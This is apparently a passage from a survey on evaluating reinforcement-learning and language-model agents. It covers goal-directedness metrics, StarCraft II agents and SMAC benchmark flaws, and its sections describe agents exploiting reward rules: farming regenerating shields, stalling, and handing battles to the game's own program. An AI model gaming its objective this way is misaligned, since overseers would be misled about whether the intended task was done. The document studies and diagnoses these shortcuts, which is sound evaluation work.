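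MEG measures evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal, not how well it succeeds. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the cheese, the same as a mouse that always finds it. Easier goals also give lower scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, MEG for the true goal fell even though the agent always acted optimally. This happened because more policies could reach a large target without aiming for it. Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be too slow in complex environments. Their experiments used a grid of 40 squares.

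### Whether an agent uses the abilities it has

An agent can also have the right goal and pursue it halfheartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its ability that an agent puts to use:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

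The three terms are the agent's average return, the return from random actions, and the return the agent would get if it fully used its abilities. An agent that fully uses its abilities scores 1, whether it is weak or strong.

The return an agent would get by fully using its abilities is hard to estimate. To do so, Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into parts, set in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one task, a language model gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates. Suppose that towers built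 from random pairs average 15 centimeters, the simulated builder's towers 17 and the model's 16.5. The model beats random choice by 1.5 centimeters and the simulated builder beats it by 2, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The models date from March and April 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

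The method assumes that the model can combine the parts and that it tries at least as hard on a part alone as on the whole. If it were equally careless with both, the simulated builder would be careless too, and the model would seem fully goal-directed. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model whose training rewarded short answers might take few measurements to keep its response brief.

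CoinRun shows another problem with using a random baseline. An agent that pressed buttons at random would probably collect few coins, so an agent that only ran right would seem to be using much of its ability to get them. The standard agent beats Armstrong and colleagues' rightward baseline by only 3.63 percentage points, while the ACE agent, whose 71.70% stands in for full ability, beats it by 16.20. The standard agent's score is therefore 3.63 / 16.20, or about 0.22, and even that may come from surviving longer.

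Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, without dividing each task into parts. They used standard benchmark results to predict how well fifteen language-model services would carry out individual operations as agents, then measured how far actual performance differed from the predictions. Services with similar benchmark results could differ substantially in execution, and the differences were consistent across subsets of tasks.

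A model may also fail because it has misread the situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for such cases in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) by examining a language model's internal activity as well as its moves. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square in grids of various sizes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance, so it was not relying on a habit such as going right. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

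They then trained a separate network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model placed itself, the goal and the walls. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many errors may therefore come from a faulty map rather than from pursuing the goal weakly, although with only four possible moves some of the matches could be chance. The model also may not use this map to choose its moves, since its choices did not change when the researchers altered the activity they had read the map from, one layer at a time.

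## The first StarCraft II learning agents and what they were compared with

The CoinRun agent's success rate meant little until researchers compared it with an agent that ignored the coin. StarCraft II scores also mean little without a comparison. In one short exercise, a learning agent averaged 101 points, more than twice one person's score and less than half of another's. In the full game, agents are usually compared with the game's built-in computer player, so their win rates depend on how good that player is.

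### The game and its built-in opponent

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment, usually for two players. Each player starts with a base and a few workers, who gather minerals and gas. Players use these resources to produce more workers and soldiers, construct buildings and research better technology. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Players choose from three races, each with its own units and buildings: the human Terrans, the technologically advanced Protoss and the fast-breeding Zerg.

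Spending on workers or a second base brings in more resources later but leaves fewer soldiers for now. The right balance depends on what the opponent is doing, and because most of the map is hidden, players have to send scouts to find out. Games last from a few minutes to an hour, and which building a player chooses early on can decide a battle much later.

StarCraft II's built-in opponent follows hand-written rules and has ten difficulty levels. At the top three, it cheats by getting extra resources or seeing parts of the map that should be hidden. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) chose it as a first test for learning agents because it is fast, consistent and far better than random play. They also warned that its strategies are narrow and easy to exploit.

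### No wins against the easiest level

Vinyals and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and Blizzard, trained their agents with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm of the time. The agents saw simplified images of the map and chose from about 300 types of action roughly three times a second, a reasonable pace for an intermediate player. The team tried three neural network designs and trained each 100 times with different settings. The agents played as Terrans against a Terran opponent set to the easiest level. Games still going after 30 minutes counted as ties.

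None of the agents learned to win a single game. One version of the reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The most successful agent trained with this reward learned to avoid constant losses by flying its Terran buildings out of the enemy's range. The easiest opponent then had trouble destroying them before the time limit.

An agent that ties every game has an average result of 0, the same as one that wins half its games and loses the rest. Separate counts of wins, ties and losses would distinguish them. The reward correctly ranked a win above a tie, but the agent had settled into a poor local optimum, like the HalfCheetah on its back.

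The team also tried giving agents a reward at every step equal to the change in the score that the game shows players at the end. This score adds up the player's unspent resources, research, units and buildings. Mining raises it, and losing units or buildings lowers it. Buying something leaves it unchanged, because the purchase counts for as much as the resources it cost. Most agents trained on this score left their starting workers to mine and built nothing.

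Leaving the first workers alone was a poor way to earn even the reward the agents had, because extra workers would have raised the score faster. It looks like reward hacking because a player can raise the score without ever attacking. The team saw the same behavior in CollectMineralsAndGas, a small exercise that rewards only collecting resources in a limited time. The best network there averaged 3,978, while two human players averaged 6,880 and 7,566. Only the best agent of one network design learned to build more workers.

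### Two people, two verdicts

CollectMineralsAndGas is one of seven mini-games that Vinyals and colleagues built to test separate skills on small maps. They regard the mini-games as "unit tests" that an agent should pass fairly easily if it is to have a chance at the full game. Their two human players were a DeepMind game tester, whom they describe as a novice, and a grandmaster, who plays at a professional level.

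Researchers often compare results across games with a human-normalized score, which puts random play at 0% and a person's score at 100%:

$$\text{human-normalized score} = 100\% \times \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{random}}}.$$

In the mini-game DefeatRoaches, the agent starts with nine marines (basic Terran soldiers) against four roaches (Zerg creatures). When it kills all four, four more appear and it gets five new marines. Each dead roach earns 10 points and each dead marine loses 1. Random play averages 1 point, the best network 101, the tester 41 and the grandmaster 215. After subtracting the random score from each, the network's normalized score is 100/40, or 250%, against the tester and 100/214, or 47%, against the grandmaster.

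A player who clears $w$ waves of roaches and then loses every marine scores $35w - 9$, plus 10 for each further roach killed. If the games end this way, the average scores correspond to between one and two waves for the tester, about three for the network and about six for the grandmaster.

The last two columns of this table apply the formula to all seven mini-games, taking the best of the three network designs each time:

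| Mini-game | Random play | Best network | Tester | Grandmaster | Relative to tester | Relative to grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 100% | 93% |
| CollectMineralShards | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 | 75% | 54% |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | 4 | 49 | 46 | 61 | 107% | 79% |
| DefeatRoaches | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 | 250% | 47% |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | 23 | 96 | 729 | 727 | 10% | 10% |
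| CollectMineralsAndGas | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 | 58% | 53% |
| BuildMarines | under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 | about 4% | about 4% |

The average over the seven mini-games is about 86% relative to the tester but just under 50% relative to the grandmaster. Without DefeatRoaches, the average relative to the tester drops to 59%.

The tester is a weak reference for DefeatRoaches. Vinyals and colleagues also ran a random search, which creates many networks with random weights, plays 20 episodes with each and keeps the one with the highest average score. The search scored 51 without any training, 10 points more than the tester.

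Random search is an even more informative comparison on BuildMarines, which the team considers perhaps the closest of the seven to the full game. The agent has to build workers, collect resources and construct two kinds of building before it can produce any marines. The trained networks averaged 6 marines at best, while random search produced 8 and random play fewer than one. Training with reward therefore achieved nothing that chance and selection could not. A network trained to imitate players in 800,000 human games also did better than the reward-trained agents, even though it was playing the full game, with many more actions to choose from. AlphaStar, which later reached the top league on the human ranking ladder, began by imitating human games too.

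The networks' figures are also flattering because each comes from the best of 100 runs with different settings. The networks would look even better if judged by their best single episodes. In DefeatRoaches, one network's best episode scored 373, above the grandmaster's best of 363, although its average was less than half the grandmaster's.

### Four outcomes in place of one win rate

When there is more than one way to win, a win rate can be as uninformative as an average score. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, between the mini-games and the full game in complexity, that reports how each episode ended. A cliff divides the map in half, and only two bridges join the halves. The agent controls five marines and can win either by moving one of them to a beacon or by killing all the enemy marines. Either one ends the episode, so the agent has to choose.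 There is no economy and no hidden area, and the enemies stand still until provoked.

An episode has four possible outcomes: a navigation win at the beacon, a combat win, a combat loss in which all five marines die, or a timeout after five minutes. In the benchmark's three layouts, the cliff separates the agent's marines from both the beacon and the enemies, from only the beacon, or from only the enemies. Each layout comes with three, five or eight enemies, which makes nine configurations. Exact starting positions vary between episodes, so an agent can't rely on a fixed route.

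The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \Delta_{\text{beacon}} + \Delta_{\text{enemy}} + 0.05\,(h_{\text{enemy}} - h_{\text{own}}) + k + r_{\text{end}}.$$

The first two terms are the average distances by which the marines moved closer to the beacon and to the middle of the enemy group. The next two are the health that each side lost, and $k$ is the number of enemies killed. The final term applies only when the episode ends, and is 25 for a navigation win, 10 for a combat win, −10 for a combat loss and −15 for a timeout. One of the three algorithms also lost a point for each of its marines that died.

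Panda and colleagues tested three algorithms: QMIX and two variants of PPO, MaskPPO and MAPPO. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps on every configuration, with three seeds, and tested each final policy on 32 episodes.

| Layout | Main result |
|---|---|
| Beacon and enemies both across the cliff | Mostly timeouts, a few navigation wins, almost no combat wins |
| Enemies nearer | Mostly timeouts, with more combat losses than combat wins |
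| Beacon nearer | More navigation wins, especially for MAPPO and MaskPPO, but still many timeouts |

The agents rarely won by fighting, even when their marines outnumbered the enemy five to three. A win rate alone would have shown that the agents did best when the beacon was nearby, but not that they had hardly learned to fight. With only three seeds, the results are weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

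Panda and colleagues attribute the timeouts to indecision, but the reward may have contributed. A timeout has the lowest final reward of the four outcomes, a penalty of 15, but it comes 600 steps after the start. All three algorithms used a discount factor of 0.99, so at the start of an episode the timeout penalty counts for only $15 \times 0.99^{600}$, or about 0.04, while losing a battle after 100 steps counts for about 3.7. An agent that expects to lose the fight and has not learned to find the beacon does better by stalling, much as the 2017 agent did with its flying buildings. Reaching the beacon would still have earned far more than stalling or losing.

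The four outcomes also can't show whether the agent was trying to reach the beacon. In an early pilot, an agent trained with PPO kept sending one marine toward the upper right, wherever the beacon was. It won when the beacon happened to be on the way, which the benchmark would count as a navigation win. Panda and colleagues noticed the habit by watching the agent play. A scripted marine that always walks in one direction would be a useful baseline, just as an agent that only runs right was in CoinRun.

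In two later pilots, the list of available attacks leaked the enemies' locations, so agents could find them without searching. The team judged those results unreliable and removed exact positions from the agents' observations. In the final version, an attack becomes available only when the enemy is within range.

### Language models against the built-in opponent

Many recent agents for the full game use a language model. The model reads a written description of the game and usually chooses broad commands, such as building a second base, while ordinary code picks the location and controls the units. Researchers mostly test these agents against levels 5 to 7 of the built-in opponent, where level 7 is the strongest that does not cheat.

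*Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2025) describes HIMA, an agent built from three small models that imitate professional players and a larger one that combines their proposals into a plan. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) describes EpicStar, which looks up similar moments from past wins. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents StarEvolve, an agent that commands individual units and was trained further on good decisions from winning games. The agent in *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a fast model that picks actions with GPT-6, which makes longer-term plans.

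| Agent | Match-up | Games per level | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpicStar with GPT-4o-mini | Protoss against Zerg | 40 | 67.5% | 30% | – |
| HIMA | Protoss against Zerg | 50 | 92% | 84% | 82% |
| HIMA | Terran against Zerg | 50 | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| StarEvolve, after training | Each race against itself | 60 | – | 72% | 73% |
| JEV-Star | Protoss against Zerg | 1 or 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

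The two HIMA rows show how much an agent's results can depend on its race. At level 7, HIMA won 82% of its games against Zerg as Protoss and none as Terran. Ahn and colleagues suspect that Terran armies need more precise control than HIMA's broad commands allow. Most earlier agents played only one of the nine possible match-ups, usually Protoss against Zerg, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would play the other eight.

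JEV-Star won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, but even if they had all been at the same level, a 95% confidence interval for the win rate would reach down to about 40%. The games also used only one map and one match-up. The agent lost its only game at level 8, where the opponent can see more of the map than it should. Ma and colleagues accept that their sample is too small for a reliable win rate.

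Papers also use the level names inconsistently. "VeryHard" means level 6 in *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025), where GPT-3.5 with instructions from expert players won 75% of games, but level 7 for Shen and colleagues. Their comparison of StarEvolve with an earlier agent lists the earlier agent's 8.33% win rate under "VeryHard", although other papers give that figure for level 6. This mistake puts StarEvolve at a disadvantage in the comparison, because it faced the stronger opponent. StarEvolve also did no worse at level 7 than at level 6, so the levels may not be an even scale of difficulty for every agent.

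The built-in opponent can also play in different styles. Wu and Hu tested five of them, with eight games per style at each level. At level 6, EpicStar won three of eight games against the "power" style but only one of eight against early rushes. An agent's win rate at one level therefore depends on the mix of styles it meets, although eight games per style is too few to measure the differences well.

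### What a win over it shows

An agent that beats level 7 can run an economy, build an army and finish a game, which none of the 2017 agents could do. But the whole system produces the win, including any scripts and stored games it uses. Wu and Hu filled EpicStar's memory with five wins by a rule-based program. When they stopped the language model from proposing new actions, leaving the agent to rely on those stored games, it still won 24 of 40 games at level 5 (60%), compared with 27 (67.5%) for the full system. Against a fixed opponent at this level, copying decisions from earlier wins worked nearly as well as using the full system.

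JEV-Star shows that the surrounding code can also limit an agent's performance. When its fast model played alone against level 2, it had not won after 20 minutes. It kept buying whatever it could afford and never had more than 335 minerals when it chose an action. A second base costs 400, and the code offered only affordable actions, so the model could never choose to build one. In the combined system, GPT-6 could set a second base as a goal, and the code then held back other spending. Ma and colleagues also improved other parts of the system between the two versions, so the comparison does not show how much the planning contributed.

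The tests also differed in how much time the agents had to think. JEV-Star played while the game kept running, whereas *Orak* (2025) paused the game whenever the language model was working. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both won all four of their games with the pause. Pausing is a reasonable way to test planning, but those wins don't show that the models could keep up with the game. The 2017 agents also had as long as they needed for each action, so extra time alone doesn't explain the improvement since then.

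*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) improved the planning itself by adding a model that predicts the results of a proposed action, so that the agent can revise the action before taking it. This raised win rates by 30%, 15% and 30% at levels 5, 6 and 7. Planning helps less with precise control of units, and agents' skill at this varies widely across small battles. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AVA*, tested models that can also see the screen, and their abstract reports win rates of 75–90%. GPT-4o won 81% of the time in a simple battle between marines, but it averaged only 30.9% over twelve battles and won no games in two of them.

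These results are harder to translate into human terms. Wu and Hu roughly equate levels 5 and 6 of the built-in opponent with entry-level and above-average human players. But a person can notice a weakness and change plans, while the built-in opponent keeps following its rules. Vinyals and colleagues noted in 2017 that even amateurs could beat the best StarCraft programs of the time.

Matches between agents provide another check on the results of games against the built-in opponent. HIMA won all ten of its games against each of three earlier language-model agents, which is consistent with its better record against the built-in opponent. But it played all of these games as Protoss, its strongest race, so they don't show whether it would also win as Terran. They also don't show how any of the four agents would do against a person.

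## StarCraft unit battles won by shortcuts

A full game of StarCraft II mixes economy, planning and fighting, so a win rate gives little idea of which of these an agent does well. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark from 2019, keeps only the fighting, in 14 small battles against units that the game controls. Each opposing unit has its own learning agent, which sees only what is within its sight range and cannot send messages to the others. The agents share one reward, and the usual measure of success is their win rate.

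*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) describes SMAC as perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperating agents, and notes that recent algorithms win nearly every battle in most of its scenarios. But agents have found shortcuts that let them score well with little of the skill SMAC's designers wanted to measure. Some of these shortcuts were discovered while the designers were building the benchmark, and others only after hundreds of papers had used it.

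### Damage that counted more than once

An untrained team almost never wins, so SMAC also rewards progress during the battle. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, describe the rule, which they copied for a faster imitation of the benchmark. In symbols, the shared reward at each step is

$$r_t = 20 \times \frac{d_t + 10k_t + 200w_t}{H + 10n + 200}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the number of health and shield points that the enemies lose in that step, $k_t$ is the number of enemies killed in that step, and $w_t$ is 1 if the team has just won and 0 otherwise. $H$ is the enemies' total health and shields at the start, and $n$ is the number of enemies. A team that kills every enemy gets a return of exactly 20, as long as no enemy recovers any points.

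Each Protoss unit has a shield on top of its health, which attackers must remove before they can do lasting harm. The shield grows back once the unit has gone a while without taking damage. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of SMAC's designers, gave Dharna and colleagues a first-hand account of agents that could have finished off a Protoss unit but instead repeatedly let its shield recover and shot it off again. The fault resembles the one in CoastRunners, where the targets also came back.

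If there are five enemies, each with 100 health points and 50 shield points, the denominator is 750 + 50 + 200 = 1,000. Each point of damage therefore adds 0.02 to the return, and each shield that grows back is worth another 1.

| What the team does | Return | Win? |
|---|---|---|
| Kills all five enemies without delay | 20 | Yes |
| Lets ten shields grow back and removes them again, then kills all five | 30 | Yes |
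| Kills four, then removes the last enemy's shield eight times | 20.8 | No |

Dharna and colleagues don't say what first revealed the real agents' shortcuts. In this example, a low win rate would expose the team in the last row but not the one in the middle row, which wins every battle. A return above 20 would expose both teams.

They report that SMAC's designers patched the exploit, again without saying how. One repair that would work is to subtract any points the enemies regain. If $E_t$ is the enemies' total health and shields at step $t$, the damage terms over a battle of $T$ steps then add up to

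$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(E_t - E_{t+1}) = E_0 - E_T.$$

If the reward subtracts every point that enemy units regain, the return depends only on how the battle starts and ends, so repeated damage and regeneration can't raise it. Michalski and colleagues believe that SMAC's code subtracts these points. But they also write that regeneration can push the return above 20, which could not happen if the code subtracted all of them.

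Michalski and colleagues considered the subtraction an oversight, because it penalizes agents for healing that is not their fault. They left it out of SMAClite, which brought the exploit back in a new form. In the scenario MMM2, each side has a medivac, a flying unit that heals its allies. Agents trained in SMAClite with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, killed the enemy medivac last and stopped shooting at other enemies so that the medivac could heal them. Their average return was 24.63, while the best algorithms in the original SMAC barely reached 17.5. Michalski and colleagues noticed the trick when they examined how the agents fought, but anyone who looked only at the learning curve would have mistaken it for better play.

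### Battles fought by the game's own program

Removing the rewards for damage altogether would also stop agents from farming shields. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's designers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without these rewards. The agents' reward kept rising, and the researchers thought the teams were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the benchmark controlled their units. The software then returned control of the units to StarCraft II's built-in program, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", and that program fought the battle.

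This is an environment exploit, and it is harder to detect from scores than the shield cycle because the team did win, so a higher win rate could not show that the agents had hardly taken part. A better reward would not have helped, because rewarding wins was already as close to the intended goal as the designers could get. Researchers could have found the problem by measuring the share of time each unit spent under its agent's control, but they would have had to suspect a handover before they thought of measuring it.

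The designers changed how the software handles the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. They could have penalized agents for leaving instead, but any team could still have used the program if it gained more from the help than it lost in penalties.

### Policies that saw only the time step

After these repairs, the agents at least had to win the battles themselves, but they might still have done so without using what they observed. If a battle always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same results, a team can win by repeating a fixed list of actions.

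Ellis and colleagues tested how close SMAC comes to this. They trained ordinary policies, which received the usual observations plus the time step, and open-loop policies, which received only the time step and the unit's identity. An open-loop policy can learn to make unit 3 attack at step 12, but not to make a unit retreat when its health is low. The learning algorithm could still use the full state of the battle during training, as SMAC normally allows, but the open-loop policies had no access to it when they acted.

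They trained both kinds of policy with MAPPO. On the maps that MAPPO's open-loop policies could not fully solve, they also tried QMIX, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of the whole team's actions. The letters in scenario names stand for unit types, so 2s3z has two stalkers and three zealots on each side.

| Scenarios | Open-loop result |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | No visible difference from the ordinary policy with MAPPO |
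| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | High win rates, but well below the ordinary policy |
| 2c_vs_64zg | MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well |
| MMM2 | QMIX did well |
| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | Neither algorithm learned a good policy |

Open-loop policies did much worse overall, but they failed completely on only four of the 14 maps. A team that ignores its enemies can win nearly every battle on 2s3z, so a near-perfect win rate there doesn't show whether a team reacts to them. The open-loop policies were trained from scratch, so their results show what the battles require, whereas Gleave and colleagues' masking test showed what one trained robot relied on.

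The four failures are harder to interpret. The agents are outnumbered on all four maps, most heavily in corridor, where six zealots must hold a narrow passage against 24 zerglings. These battles may vary too much for a fixed list of actions to work, or a winning list may exist that the algorithms could not find.

The open-loop policies also had slightly more information than their description suggests. SMAC stops with an error if an agent chooses an unavailable action, such as attacking an enemy out of range, so it supplies a filter that excludes those actions. The attacks that remain reveal which enemies are near. Panda and colleagues found the same kind of leak in the pilots for Two-Bridge. This may have helped the policies time their attacks, though they could not learn from it which enemy was weakest or how much health they had left.

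Ellis and colleagues also examined teams that had trained normally with QMIX. They trained a second network to reproduce the QMIX network's estimates of future return with some features hidden. With only the time step as input, the error peaked at about 15% of the average estimate and stayed between 5% and 10% for most of a battle. Hiding every feature increased the error most on 5m_vs_6m, one of the maps where open-loop policies failed, but only from 14% of the average estimate to about 21%.

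This second test is weaker evidence than the open-loop policies. The remaining return falls as a battle goes on, so the time step alone is bound to predict much of it. Choosing an action depends on much smaller differences in return. If attacking is worth 10 and retreating 9.8, a 5% prediction error could easily reverse their order.

### An opponent that gives no orders

The battles are so repetitive partly because of the opponent. SMAC's designers reported that StarCraft II's built-in program controlled the enemy units at the "very difficult" setting. Michalski and colleagues began to doubt this when they watched battles and the enemy units seemed to behave very simply.

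They tested this on three maps, MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor. Their agents chose actions at random but with the same random seed each time, so any change in the outcome had to come from the opponent. The enemy units behaved in exactly the same way at every difficulty level of the built-in program, and the agents' rewards were identical to at least the tenth decimal place. Neither the units' behavior nor the rewards changed even when they removed the enemy player from the game, leaving nobody in control of the enemy units.

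Michalski and colleagues concluded that the built-in program almost certainly never gives the enemy units any orders. Their only order comes from a script in each map file, which sends them toward a fixed point, usually where the agents' units start, and has them attack anything they meet on the way. The enemies still choose targets by the game's automatic rules, so they react to the agents, but they can't change strategy.

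The test covered only three maps, and agents that act at random would not provoke every response that a good team might. But a program with any influence on the battle would probably have changed the results well before the tenth decimal place. The result doesn't conflict with Foerster's story, which concerned the agents' own units in an early version of the benchmark. It does mean that the label "very difficult" gives no information about a SMAC score, although the same setting makes a real difference in the full game.

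A team that has learned to beat one script may still fail after small changes in how the enemies move. Michalski and colleagues trained teams in SMAClite and tested them in the original SMAC without further training. The enemies are given the same order in both, but SMAClite uses different code to steer units around each other and leaves out attack animations.

| Scenario | Final return in SMAClite | Return in SMAC at the start of training | Return in SMAC after training |
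|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 16.22 | 0 | 11.4 |
| 3s5z | 20 | 3.09 | 8.96 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 18.1 | 3.13 | 9.33 |
| MMM2 | 24.63 | 1.87 | 6.70 |
| corridor | 20.25 | 3.35 | 4.48 |
| bane_vs_bane | 19.14 | 18.97 | 19.84 |

Training in SMAClite raised the agents' return in SMAC on every map, and Michalski and colleagues take this as evidence that the two environments require similar skills. But on the corridor map, the return in SMAC was hardly higher than at the start of training. The agents had learned to form a line that the zerglings in SMAClite crowded against, and the zerglings in StarCraft II are much better at surrounding a line.

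The last row shows another problem, which is that a high return may owe little to training. On bane_vs_bane, a trained team had a return of 19.84 out of 20, but a team at the very beginning of training already had 18.97.

### Random teams and restricted sight

Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 so that a memorized list of actions would no longer work. Before each battle, it randomly draws each side's units from three types, with fixed probabilities, and randomizes their starting positions. In some battles the two teams start in mirrored positions, and in others the agents start in the center with enemies along the four diagonals. SMACv2 also gives most units their true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for every type.

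They trained four standard algorithms and an open-loop version of MAPPO on 15 scenarios, with three training runs each. The open-loop policies did not learn to play well in any scenario. QMIX and MAPPO, which do well on every map in the original SMAC, won roughly half their battles when the teams were the same size and very few when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23. Hiding every feature from the value estimates now added at least 0.12 to the relative error on every map tested, compared with at most 0.07 in SMAC.

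The open-loop policies failed on SMACv2, so the teams with high win rates on the easier maps must have used what they observed. The drop in win rates alone would not show that SMACv2 is a better test, because a benchmark can also become harder in ways unrelated to the skill it measures.

Randomness still doesn't force agents to cooperate, because in both versions of the benchmark a unit can usually see every enemy that matters to its next decision and has little need for what its teammates know. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder setting, the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it as usual. Every other agent has a chance $p$ of being able to see that enemy for the rest of the battle, and they recommend setting $p$ to 0. Since agents cannot send messages, the others have to infer the enemy's position from what their teammates do.

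With six agents against five enemies, teams came close to solving some scenarios when $p$ was 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when it was 0. Raising $p$ to 0.5 helped very little. Ellis and colleagues also had to remove the filter on unavailable actions in this setting, because hiding the enemies had made little difference with the filter in place. They suggest that agents could favor attack actions at all times and rely on the filter to block those actions until an enemy came within range.

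SMACv2 fixes the fault that the open-loop test revealed, but it keeps the built-in opponent and draws its test battles from the same distribution as its training battles. A good score is therefore evidence that a team can handle new combinations of units and positions, but not that it could cope with an enemy that fights differently.

### Stratagems that were not needed

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism of SMAC in *HLSMAC*, arguing that it tests the fine control of units and hardly any strategy. Their benchmark has 12 scenarios based on the *Thirty-Six Stratagems*, a classical Chinese collection of military ruses. The maps are at least 80 squares wide, compared with 32 in SMAC, and units have special abilities such as burrowing underground. A team can often win by destroying an important building instead of killing every enemy.

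One scenario is based on the stratagem "Besiege Wei to rescue Zhao". Fourteen enemy units are attacking the agents' undefended base, and the agents' seven zealots are too far away to save it. If the zealots approach the enemy's base, a script orders all the attackers to return to it. The faster ones arrive first, so the zealots can defeat them a few at a time. Hong and colleagues tuned the scenario so that a direct attack on the fourteen units would probably fail.

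The study tested 21 algorithms with default settings on 12 scenarios. In almost 80% of the pairings of algorithm and scenario, the algorithm won no battles. In four scenarios, no algorithm won any. QMIX won 88% of battles in one scenario, 85% in another and 1% in a third, but none in the other nine. Some of these failures may be due to the default settings, since nobody tuned the algorithms for the new tasks.

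The successes are also hard to interpret. In the scenario "Secretly march to Chencang", the agents' zerglings are supposed to burrow and reach the enemy base by surprise. The RIIT algorithm won 93% of the time, but Hong and colleagues found from the replays that it did not follow this strategy. In another scenario, the agents can trap enemy zerglings by lowering and raising supply depots, which serve as gates. Human experts lower and raise them once, while the learned policies usually did so hundreds of times with no clear purpose.

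If the goal is only to win, RIIT is good at its scenario. But Hong and colleagues present the scenario as a test of strategy, and they expected most algorithms to fail without the stratagem. RIIT's win rate is evidence that the scenario can be won without it. The researchers therefore propose other measures alongside the win rate, such as how often a team uses its special abilities and how much damage it does to the main target. These measures helped explain high win rates in some scenarios. But counting how often a team uses an ability doesn't show whether any of those uses made sense, and only a comparison with human play revealed that the depots were moving for no reason.

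HLSMAC's opponents are more varied than SMAC's, but the opponent in each scenario still follows its own fixed script. A team could memorize, for example, that an enemy always retreats when zealots approach its base. Open-loop policies would be a useful baseline for these scenarios too.

### Opponents the agents had not met

Deng and colleagues released SMAC-HARD in 2024. According to Hong and colleagues, its designers were concerned that algorithms were exploiting weaknesses in one unchanging enemy. SMAC-HARD lets researchers write different scripts for the enemy, chooses among them at random, and can test a team against scripts the team never faced in training.

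*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) reports an average win rate of 73% for its method on SMAC-Hard+, compared with 44% for QMIX. SMAC-Hard+, which is easy to confuse with SMAC-HARD, consists of six of the original SMAC maps with the original opponent. They include all four maps on which the open-loop policies failed, so a high win rate there is better evidence that a team reacts to the battle than a high win rate on 2s3z, though it is evidence about only one opponent. Jo and colleagues also tested their method against SMAC-HARD's mixture of scripts, where it did better than every method they compared it with.

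*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of unfamiliar opponents. The test used SMAX, a reimplementation of SMAC that makes the enemy's behavior easy to change. Teams trained with MAPPO or QMIX against the default opponent won almost every battle against it, but their win rates collapsed when the opponent changed its strategy.

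The obvious remedy is to train against several opponents. Kim and colleagues wrote 63 enemy strategies and combined them with different starting distances between the teams to make 189 configurations. They trained teams on some of these and held others back for testing. Each result in the table is an average over five scenarios, with eight training runs per scenario. LEICA is their own method.

| Configurations used | MAPPO, seen → unseen | QMIX, seen → unseen | LEICA, seen → unseen |
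|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for training, 3 for testing | 75.7% → 66.5% | 63.7% → 61.5% | 94.9% → 89.4% |
| 10 for training, 5 for testing | 53.7% → 19.7% | 58.3% → 16.8% | 76.1% → 55.1% |
| 30 for training, 10 for testing | 53.5% → 17.2% | 52.2% → 23.4% | 63.5% → 33.9% |

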